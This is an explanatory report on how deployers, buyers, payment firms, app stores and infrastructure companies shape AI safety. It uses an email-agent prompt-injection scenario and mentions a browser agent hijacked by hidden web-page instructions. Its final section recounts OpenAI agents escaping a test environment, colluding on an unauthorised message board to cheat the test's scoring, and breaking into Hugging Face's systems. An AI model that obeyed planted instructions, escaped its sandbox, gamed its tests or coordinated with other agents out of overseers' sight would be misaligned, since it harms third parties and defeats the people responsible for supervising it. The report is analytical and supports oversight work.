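- permissions, meaning which files, accounts and tools the agent can use
- approval steps, where the agent must wait for a person's consent
- sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment so that its mistakes stay there
- logging, which records what the agent did
- emergency stops
- age checks
- telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

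### An office agent with access to email

Suppose a lettings agency uses an AI agent to answer emails from its 3,000 tenants, and a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to reply with the tenants' bank details. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The model's maker can train the model to ignore such instructions, but the agent may still obey them. If it does, the harm depends on how the agency set up the agent.

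| Design choice | What happens when the agent obeys the stranger |
|---|---|
| The agent can read every file and write to anyone | The stranger gets the bank details of 3,000 tenants |
| It can open only one tenant's file per email | The stranger gets one tenant's details |
| It can write only to addresses in the agency's records | The stranger gets nothing, unless the stranger is a tenant |
| An employee must approve any email with bank details | The email goes out only if the employee misses the problem |
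| Emails wait five minutes, and staff can stop the agent | Staff can cancel the email if they notice in time |
| The agency logs every email | The details still leak, but the agency knows whom to warn |

Sandboxing would not prevent this leak, because the agent's job is to send emails out of the sandbox. If the stranger had attached a malicious program, though, sandboxing would confine the damage to the isolated environment. A notice that an AI wrote the email wouldn't stop the leak either, but it might prompt a tenant who receives a strange demand for rent to phone the agency.

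We can estimate the monthly harm by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is wrong × chance that nobody stops it × damage if it goes through

Suppose the agent sends 10,000 emails a month and one in 1,000 wrongly discloses bank details. That makes ten leaks a month, each of which could expose all 3,000 tenants. A model that made half as many mistakes would cut the leaks to five. With the original model, an employee who caught 80% of the leaks would cut them to two. Limiting the agent to one tenant's file per email would still allow ten leaks, but each would expose only one tenant. The model's maker mainly affects how often the agent makes mistakes, while the deployer has more control over whether anyone catches them and how much damage they do.

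Approval takes staff time. Checking all 10,000 emails for 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours a month, and an employee who approves hundreds of harmless emails a day will probably stop reading them. If only 200 emails contain bank details, checking those would take just over an hour.

Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week trial in which 20 AI researchers tested agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. The agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. The trial's 11 case studies show how agents can fail, but not how often they would fail in an ordinary office.

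### What the AI Agent Index covers

The most detailed survey of safeguards in real products is by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They started with 95 candidates and selected 30 agents, using information available up to 31 December 2025. An agent had to meet three sets of criteria:

- Agency: it had to work with limited supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three uses of tools, make changes to its surroundings and handle a range of tasks.
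- Impact: it needed at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub (a measure of interest in a software project), a maker worth at least $1 billion, or a maker that belonged to a recognised group such as the Frontier Model Forum. One of these was enough.
- Practicality: it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks.

The selection includes 12 chat products, five agents that operate a web browser, and 13 business platforms where customers build their own agents. Nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The exceptions are mainly from Chinese developers that run their own models.

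Seven researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 entries in total, using public documents and, where they could, the products themselves. They found no information for 227 entries. Most of the gaps were in the eight fields on safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were blank, compared with about 8% of the other entries.

The business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields blank, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Many of these platforms leave safeguards to their customers, so agents built with the same software can differ in safety. Seven of the 13 describe guardrails that a customer can set up but describe no sandboxing. Salesforce, for example, lets customers separate public actions from private ones and advises them to check a person's identity before allowing a private action, according to the AI Agent Index entry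 for its platform.

HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, requires approval for its agents' actions by default. But customers can turn this off, and an agent that starts when a database changes can run in the background without anyone's approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use of its platform, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model.

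Several of the safeguards available to the lettings agency are poorly documented across the 30 agents:

| Safeguard | Agents |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of each action | 10 |
| Documented sandboxing | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they face an AI | 21 |

Some companies require user approval only for risky actions. Four browser agents require it for steps such as logging in or paying, and three programming agents require it before editing files or running commands. Five agents also let the user watch critical actions live.

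Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent users can pause or stop at any time, according to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* page. But the Index's researchers found hardly any opportunity to guide the agent during a task, and never saw it ask for approval. This makes the stop button less useful, because if the agent started filling in the wrong form, the user would have to notice and stop the whole task instead of correcting it.

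### Frontier makers and the rest

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made ten of the 30 agents listed in the AI Agent Index. The other 20 came from companies such as Microsoft, IBM, Perplexity and Alibaba. Some of these companies also train strong models, so this split only roughly separates frontier from non-frontier makers. The table counts the agents that Staufer and colleagues name under each finding.

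| Finding | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (10 agents) | Other makers (20 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation specific to the agent | 4 | 0 |
| Outside testing | 3 | 0 |
| Works autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 0 | 4 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 3 | 5 |
| Open-source agent software | 2 | 5 |

The three frontier developers publish more safety testing, but the number of agent-specific evaluations depends on how strictly one defines them. Staufer and colleagues usually count four, for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated safety document. The entry for Claude Code helps explain the difference, because it cites a section on misuse by agents in the underlying model's document.

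Product type accounts for some of the gap between makers. Seven of the frontier developers' ten agents are chat products, the category with the fewest blanks, while 11 of the other makers' 20 are business platforms. Company size doesn't seem to matter much by itself. The four agents with no documented way to stop them came from Alibaba, IBM, HubSpot and the smaller German company n8n. Moonshot AI and Manus disclosed the least, with information in only one of the eight safety fields.

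Known incidents were about as common in both groups. The agents may still have differed in safety, because security researchers probably examine popular products more closely.

Frontier developers can also control both the model and the product, which most deployers can't. OpenAI can therefore train the model behind ChatGPT Agent, restrict its network access and require approval at a checkout as parts of one design. ChatGPT Agent was also the only agent in the index that cryptographically signed its requests to websites, which lets a website verify where they came from. A deployer could add approval or signing without owning a model, so where other agents lack these features, limited access to the model isn't the only reason.

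### Why a blank does not mean an agent has no safeguard

A blank in the index usually means that the researchers found no public information. They recorded this as "None found" and used "None" only for a confirmed absence. They did not test the agents, so a company could have excellent sandboxing that it never described publicly. It may have withheld the details to avoid helping attackers, or because it shares them only with paying customers.

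The researchers sent each company its draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. About 23% of the companies responded, and they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The researchers also searched only in English and Mandarin. As in the study of the White House pledges, relying on published evidence favours companies with staff to write it up.

Some blanks are weak evidence about safeguards. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, where a blank may mean that none are known, and another is for benchmark results, which can measure ability rather than safety. Comet's entry has blanks for sandboxing, internal evaluation results and outside testing, but it records defences against prompt injection and a scheme for reporting security flaws. Despite these defences, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that instructions hidden in a web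 page could take control of the agent.

Missing disclosure is a problem for a deployer choosing between products. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A test of the underlying model is not a substitute, because it doesn't show what happens once the model has access to a customer's email.

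These results may already be out of date, since companies change their agents often. In late August 2026, the 2025 edition was still the latest on the AI Agent Index website.

### Character.AI and its users under 18

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, so its main risks come from long conversations. It first trained its own models, then announced in August 2024 that it would make more use of other companies' models alongside them. Over the next 15 months, it changed what teenagers saw and then ended their open-ended chats.

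| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | A Florida mother sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announces safety changes the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue. Three days later, the company describes a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | Character.AI introduces weekly activity reports for parents |
| 26 August 2025 | A Californian couple sue OpenAI over their son's suicide |
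| 11 September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
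| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, and Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters |

Character.AI's changes of October 2024 included a model less likely to show minors sensitive content, a notice after an hour of use and a clearer reminder that the characters are not real people. The company must have started work earlier, since it can't have designed all this on the day of the lawsuit or built a separate model for teenagers in three days that December. It may have acted because of the boy's death that February or because it knew families might sue. The lawsuits probably affected when it announced the changes and how far they went.

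The ban on open-ended chats was stricter than California's new law, SB 243. The law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors to take breaks. It doesn't require companies to exclude minors. But Character.AI was under other pressure by then. The company mentioned questions from regulators in its announcement, and the day before, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

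Character.AI kept teenagers away from AI characters before Meta did, but that is weak evidence that Meta followed its example. Both had received the FTC's order, and Meta had announced parental controls for its characters 12 days before Character.AI announced its ban. OpenAI chose a different measure after it was also sued, and kept ChatGPT open to teenagers. The families who sued have a better claim to have led these changes than any of the companies.

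The ban also depends on knowing who is under 18. Users can easily lie about their date of birth, so Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation system with checks by an outside company. Such estimates will wrongly exclude some adults and admit some children. Even if the checks were accurate, teenagers might not be safer, because some may have moved to apps with fewer restrictions. To find out, researchers would need to keep studying the teenagers after they stopped using Character.AI.

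### What buyers can demand

Business customers can also influence an agent's maker by refusing to buy until it answers their questions. They already seem to get some of what they ask for. Staufer and colleagues found no documented compliance standard for five of the 30 agents, but no AI safety framework for ten. The compliance standards include SOC 2, under which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international information security standard.

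Large companies routinely ask for such certificates before they buy software, which is probably why makers of business platforms have them. But a company can protect its customers' data well and still sell an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email. One newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does cover how an organisation manages AI, but like a safety framework, it is mainly about the organisation's procedures.

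A certificate may tell a buyer little about an agent. HubSpot, for example, has SOC 2 certification and paid a security company, PacketLabs, to try to break into its systems, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test. A buyer could make the purchase conditional on seeing the results, or ask for access to the agent's logs and notice before the underlying model changes.

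OpenAI's own account is unusually direct evidence that customers can change a frontier developer's practice. In March 2023, when it began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI listed changes that it attributed to six months of feedback from companies that built on its models. It would no longer train on the data they sent unless they agreed, and by default it would keep the data for only 30 days. Anthropic similarly credited METR for its own safety framework.

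The same feedback also led OpenAI to remove a safeguard, its review of customers' products before they went live. OpenAI said better automated monitoring had made this possible. Nine months earlier, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had jointly suggested such reviews as a way to enforce rules on use. Customers wanted more protection for their own data and fewer delays to their products, which suggests that buyers will press hardest for safeguards that protect themselves.

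It is much harder to find evidence that customers have made an agent's maker add approval steps or publish safety tests. Customers' influence also depends on whether they can switch suppliers. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different providers, so a customer unhappy with one model can change it without replacing the whole product. HubSpot's agents, by contrast, run only on OpenAI's models.

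### Where safety specialists should work

Even a buyer with a strong contract needs someone who understands the answers it receives. This is part of a dispute over whether AI safety experts should work mainly at frontier developers or in every organisation that uses AI.

The first argument for frontier developers is that they have access to a model's weights and checkpoints, and enough computing power to study them. They can also spot an attack spread across thousands of customers, each of whom would see only one strange request. And because nearly every agent in the index relies on one of three families of models, a specialist who makes one of those models better at resisting prompt injection improves many products at once, and the lettings agency would benefit without hiring anyone.

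*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner at a software company, argues that safety work should happen wherever AI is used. Somebody has to decide whether a particular agent needs to change every customer's record or only read one, and the model's maker can't know. The same model may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first needs to check whether it puts some groups at a disadvantage, and the model's maker doesn't have the hospital's records.

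The essay compares AI with older industries. Aircraft manufacturers employ safety engineers, but airlines must have their own safety staff too. In 2011, after the financial crisis, American regulators told banks to manage the risks of the quantitative models they used, including those built by others. A bank was supposed to have people who were independent of a model's developers and knew enough to challenge its results, though a small bank could use simpler controls.

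These comparisons are persuasive for hospitals and banks, but less so for a company whose agent only drafts advertisements. Regulators also required airlines and banks to have such staff. The EU's AI Act will impose a similar requirement for uses it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring. Organisations that use AI for these purposes will have to monitor how it works, keep logs and have competent people oversee it, but they won't need to understand the model's internal calculations.

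Many organisations have begun to assign this work, though perhaps not to people with the right skills. The essay cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. About 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance, but roughly half of the governance professionals worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance roles. The 77% is probably too high for organisations in general, because people who answer such surveys tend to work on the subject already. The essay reports that 70% of banking firms use AI agents, while fewer than 12% describe their governance as well defined and properly resourced.

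Both sides agree that deployers need some expertise, as *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, another version of the essay, acknowledges. Supporters of concentration argue that the next highly trained specialist would do more good at a frontier developer. That is plausible for someone who studies how models work internally, because few other employers could use that skill. It is much less plausible for someone good at designing permissions and investigating incidents, since that work has to be done separately for each product.

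Not every small deployer can hire a specialist. According to the essay, even smaller firms employ only one or two security staff per hundred employees, so the lettings agency might have none. It could pay an outside expert to set up the agent so that it can open only one tenant's file at a time and needs approval for anything containing bank details, then train an employee to check the logs. A hospital that relies on an agent every day would need that expertise on its own staff, because the model, the patients and the ways doctors use the agent will keep changing.

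## Can app stores, payment firms and web infrastructure companies enforce safety rules?

An AI company needs app stores to put its product on phones, payment firms to handle its card sales, and network companies to deliver its web pages. Like customers, these suppliers can press the company for safeguards, in their case by making safety a condition of service. A company that breaks the condition loses users or income, and the supplier doesn't have to prove anything in court.

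The company has a financial reason to comply when:

chance of losing access × cost of losing access > cost of complying

Suppose an image site earns $200,000 a month from card payments and would need four months to find another payment firm, so losing its current one would cost $800,000. Enforcing a ban on sexual images of real people would cost $150,000 in staff and lost sales. If the owners think ignoring the ban carries a 10% chance of losing the payment firm, the expected loss is $80,000 and ignoring it is cheaper. At 50%, the expected loss is $400,000 and complying is cheaper.

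The threat therefore works best when the site has few alternatives, because replacing the supplier takes longer. The supplier must also be able to detect the breach and have its own reason to act.

### Civitai and the payment firms

Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, had about three million registered users in late 2024. Most of the models on it are adapters, which modify a larger model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that making an adapter that imitates a particular person can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer. Of the 2,083 models of real people they examined on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

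Until May 2025, Civitai banned sexual or suggestive images of real people but allowed AI models that could generate their likenesses. Someone could upload a model of an actress with non-sexual sample pictures, and other users could download it and make sexual images of her at home.

Civitai could enforce a rule when it wanted to, but it was laxer about images of adults than of children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic images of children, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 it banned "bounties" (paid requests) for depictions of real people, but *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that such requests continued. It identified 323 posted between October 2023 and January 2025, of which 24 were sexually explicit. Ten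 of those 24 lacked Civitai's usual notice that only non-sexual images of the person are allowed.

Payment firms then forced a bigger change. In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped users earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes these steps to pressure from payment firms. The site still lost its card processor in May, so from 23 May users could no longer buy its currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

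On 22 May, the day before card payments stopped, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) explains that this was a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment partners, and that the site had to finish the removals within the week.

Civitai also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Its requirement that platforms remove such images on request took effect only in May 2026, according to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026). The law didn't require Civitai to delete fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones, which Civitai's new rule covered. The payment partners' condition therefore explains better than the law why the ban was so broad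 and sudden.

Several studies counted the models of real people available before and after the ban, but their methods differed. Hawkins and colleagues counted models with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used the site's marker for models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic later gave their list of deleted models to a journalist, who traced some of them for 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model-sharing sites by keyword.

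| Models counted | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai | December 2024 | 34,439 | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Adapters marked as real people on Civitai | January 2025 | 33,804 | Wagner and Cetinic |
| Models of real people deleted by Civitai | After May 2025 | At least 50,000 | 404 Media |
| Deleted models found on Hugging Face | After May 2025 | Over 5,000 | 404 Media |
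| Models of real people found by keyword on eight sites | May 2026 | 935 | Wang, Xu and Lin |

The number deleted is higher than the earlier counts partly because people kept uploading models. They added almost 2,400 with the "Celebrity" tag in December 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

The 935 models found in 2026 can't be used to estimate how many survived, because Wang, Xu and Lin searched with keywords taken from the sites' rules. That search could easily miss a model labelled only with an actress's name.

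### Where the deleted models went

At least a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model". A separate website listed what each file really was and where to download it. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. Hawkins and colleagues read its rules as banning models of people who haven't consented, but 404 Media found no explicit ban.

Wang, Xu and Lin also studied CivArchive, an archive that publishes no content policy and links to copies of models stored elsewhere. They found 23,947 models made for purposes that the main sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual and often involving no real person. The original site had banned about 12% of these, but people could still get them through CivArchive. That figure doesn't measure the share of banned models that survived, because the sample could not include models that had disappeared everywhere.

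The researchers traced 3,820 of the archive's files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could therefore remove many of these copies by acting against a few hundred users, although some would probably open new accounts.

Other model makers moved to Tensor.Art, a rival site. In July 2025 it also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, calling the change temporary and citing pressure from payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment firms can put pressure on each commercial site that users move to, but they have little power over free archives and file-sharing networks. Medeiros and colleagues found guides on the forum 4chan that linked to shared files of 156 adapters imitating 141 female celebrities.

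Mentions of such tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show how much discussion there was before it. In July, one user complained that people now had to make their own models and that models of two particular celebrities couldn't be found, which suggests that the ban did make these models harder to get.

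Civitai's ban on content depicting real people probably reduced casual access to such models, since 50,000 of them are no longer on a popular site where anyone could search for a celebrity by name. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, at least for a time. But people had downloaded the "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times by the end of 2024, and Civitai can't delete those copies. No study has measured whether people made fewer abusive images after the ban.

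### Apple, Google and Grok

Most people install phone apps from stores run by Apple and Google. Apple's rules ban content that is "offensive" or "just plain creepy", according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). That wording gives Apple wide discretion over AI apps, but makes it hard for developers to predict what Apple will remove.

At the start of 2026, Elon Musk's social network X filled with sexual images of women and minors that its chatbot, Grok, had made without their consent. On 9 January, three Democratic senators demanded that Apple and Google remove both the X and Grok apps until X fixed the problem (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off*, 2026). They asked for a written reply by 23 January.

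X appeared to have already stopped non-paying users from making images with Grok in replies to posts, but paying subscribers could still do so, and the tools remained available in the separate Grok app. Neither store had removed the apps when the senators wrote, so removal can't explain this partial change. X was also under pressure from officials around the world.

The breach was public, and losing both stores would have hurt X badly, but Apple and Google seem to have lacked a strong enough reason to act. Removing X would have affected millions of people who never made such images and started a fight with a powerful company. Apple and Google defend their control over apps partly by claiming, including in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators tried to give them a reason to act by warning that inaction would undermine this claim, as quoted in *Wyden, Markey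 and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

X's size can't be the whole explanation, because the stores have also failed to keep out much smaller offenders. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 "nudify" apps in the two stores. These apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

Removing Grok would also have had a limited effect. It would have stopped new installations, but people could still have used X and Grok in a web browser or switched to a nudify app.

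The senators contrasted the stores' inaction with their quick removal of other apps that the Trump administration claimed put immigration officers at risk. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* quotes the senators as saying that those apps neither created nor hosted harmful or illegal content. If the senators are right, the stores responded faster to the administration's wishes than to a breach of their own rules.

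Government action through an app store should be distinguished from the store's own enforcement. DeepSeek was temporarily removed from app stores in South Korea in 2025 because the country's privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data. The removal shows that app stores can be useful to governments, but it is little evidence of what safety standards Apple and Google would enforce by themselves. The immigration apps are harder to classify, because informal government pressure can lead to a removal that looks like a company's own decision.

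### Cloudflare and AI crawlers

Cloudflare helps deliver and protect about a fifth of the web. Requests to sites that use it reach Cloudflare first, so it can block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The dispute over crawlers is about consent and payment for people's work rather than dangerous outputs, but it also tests whether an infrastructure company can enforce rules on AI companies.

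Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but a crawler's operator can choose to ignore it. Cloudflare's block doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation, because it stops crawlers that Cloudflare recognises from receiving the page.

On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) explains that crawlers could previously collect pages if a site's owner did nothing. Publishers had wanted more control over this use of their work. The default matters because many owners never adjust their settings, just as many developers fill in whatever Hugging Face's form suggests.

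A year later, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) divided crawlers by purpose and set new defaults for sites joining from 15 September 2026. By default, Cloudflare blocks crawlers that collect training data or act as agents for users on pages with advertisements, but still allows search crawlers. Many site owners want search engines to find their sites, even if they don't want AI companies to train on their articles.

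The categories overlap in practice. Cloudflare classes 51.8% of crawling as training, 8.6% as search and 36.6% as mixed, according to figures reproduced in *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*. A site that blocks a mixed crawler may also disappear from search results. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, a post on a personal blog, warns that some owners will block Google this way without realising it.

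The available measurements of crawler behaviour concern robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) gave crawlers a score between 0 and 1 for how well they followed three instructions, where 1 means full compliance. The results for AI search crawlers were:

| Instruction | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Wait 30 seconds between pages | 0.895 |
| Visit only certain pages | 0.673 |
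| Stay off the whole site | 0.348 |

These crawlers complied least with the instruction that required them to give up the most. Their high compliance with the instruction to wait between visits may be partly accidental, since a crawler that rarely visits will leave long gaps regardless of the file's instructions.

Other studies are more favourable to the largest companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, while AI bots as a whole complied only moderately. Some apparent breaches came from programs pretending to be a well-known crawler. Researchers can detect these programs by comparing a visitor's stated name with its internet address, as in the tests described in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024).

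These results explain why a publisher might want more than robots.txt, but they don't measure how well Cloudflare's block works. A crawler can ignore robots.txt without hiding its identity, but it has to disguise itself to get past the block. To measure the block, researchers would need to send crawlers that identify themselves and crawlers that are disguised to test sites, and count the pages each received.

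Even a perfect block would cover only sites that use it. An AI company could look for the same article on a site that has republished it, or use an older copy. It could also pay the publisher, as Cloudflare and many publishers hope. Nobody has measured how much material Cloudflare's default has kept out of training data.

### Speed, reach and fairness

Supporters of private enforcement can point to its speed. Civitai had about a week to remove its models of real people, while the American law signed that week gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing intimate images. Payment firms can also reach companies in many countries without waiting for each legislature to act. They don't have to identify the anonymous person who made a model, because they can pressure the site that hosts it.

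But the people affected have few of the protections a court would offer. Civitai's users had no contract with the new payment partners and no obvious way to appeal to them. The ban removed satire along with abuse. 404 Media found that the deleted files included two models of Vladimir Putin, which someone might have used to mock him. A fairer process would give people notice and time to object, but even Civitai's short notice helped users copy models before the site deleted them.

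Suppliers also apply their rules unevenly, sometimes ignoring them until journalists write about it, which makes the rules hard to plan around. The payment firm Stripe kept serving Civitai although Stripe's published policy excluded "adult content and services", according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn*.

Commercial motives help explain which rules suppliers enforce. A payment firm has an obvious reason to avoid association with pornography, but much less reason to care whether an office agent leaks bank details. This caution can also harm lawful work. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticises payment firms for using their power against Itch.io, a site where independent developers sell games. Cloudflare has a more direct commercial interest, since it announced a tool for charging visitors alongside its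 2026 controls. Publishers may benefit from the tool, but Cloudflare is helping to set the rules for a market where it hopes to sell services.

Private enforcement is easiest to defend when the harm is serious and the rule is narrow enough for an outsider to check. A ban on models advertised for making sexual images of real people without their consent would meet that standard better than a ban on everything "creepy". The company enforcing the rule should also publish its reasons and offer an appeal.

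Medeiros and colleagues doubt that any single company's action will be enough, and recommend that payment firms, hosting sites and others coordinate. That would make it harder for abusers to move elsewhere, but mistakes would do more harm. A site that one payment firm drops unfairly can look for another firm, but if every firm relied on the same blacklist, the site could only appeal.

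## What changed after Hugging Face disclosed an attack by OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, looking for ways to pass the test. Hugging Face published an account of the attack before either company knew whose agents were responsible. Within six weeks, OpenAI had admitted responsibility, paused some of its training and let outsiders examine what its models had done. Unlike app stores and payment firms, Hugging Face could not pressure OpenAI by threatening to cut it off. Some of these steps would probably have happened without the disclosure.

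### How OpenAI discovered its part in the attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had carried out the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets its users download, and it had told law enforcement. It did not know which AI model the agents ran on.

OpenAI first got in touch as a customer. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

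- 17 July: OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: OpenAI's security monitoring flags unusual activity linked to an internal test. Staff see no connection with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contact the company again. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and has found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.
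- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

Willison (2026) says in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that his favourite detail is the exchange of 20 July, because OpenAI learned that it was the attacker by asking its victim to cancel credentials.

Hugging Face's private records seem to have mattered more to this discovery than its public post. Without the post, OpenAI's alarm would still have gone off on 19 July, and OpenAI's staff would still have found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies could then have compared their findings in private.

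The post probably did more to make the answer public. By 20 July journalists were covering an attack by unidentified agents, for example in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent once it knew the agents were its own. It had not disclosed earlier problems when they happened. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet. In late June, after another alert, the staff on call decided the test could continue. The public learned of these episodes only in August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described them as warnings the company had missed or failed to act on. They were less serious than breaking into another company, so OpenAI might have disclosed the July attack even without the post, but perhaps later and in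 less detail.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the weights of the experimental model mainly responsible for the attack and, on 25 July, stopped all use of it. It also paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards models for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this two-week pause on 18 August. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

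On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out new rules. Software must monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, whenever that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work after any of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

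OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

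The review was independent, and the investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, so it left out the warnings in May and June. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards or planned remedies, and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. OpenAI therefore relies on its own tests for its claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

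In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations, none with frontier models of their own, much broader access and a regular role inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, they may see unreleased models, source code and training data, and talk to the researchers involved. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

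The disclosure explains some of these changes better than others.

| Change at OpenAI | What the disclosure may have added | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Admission of 21 July | Public interest in an unexplained attack | OpenAI's own evidence and its contact with Hugging Face |
| Training pause | Pressure to be seen to act | Concern about its models' behaviour and the abilities of its next model, Astra |
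| Monitoring rules | Very little | OpenAI's internal findings |
| Review by METR and Redwood | A known victim and a public demand for answers | METR's earlier work with OpenAI |
| Outside evaluators in November | A well-known example for critics to cite | A White House accord and legal pressure |

The monitoring rules address problems that only OpenAI could see. It already had software to monitor its models' reasoning but had not run it on these tests. It also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI is now training models to say when a task seems impossible and stop safely, a need that Hugging Face could not have known about.

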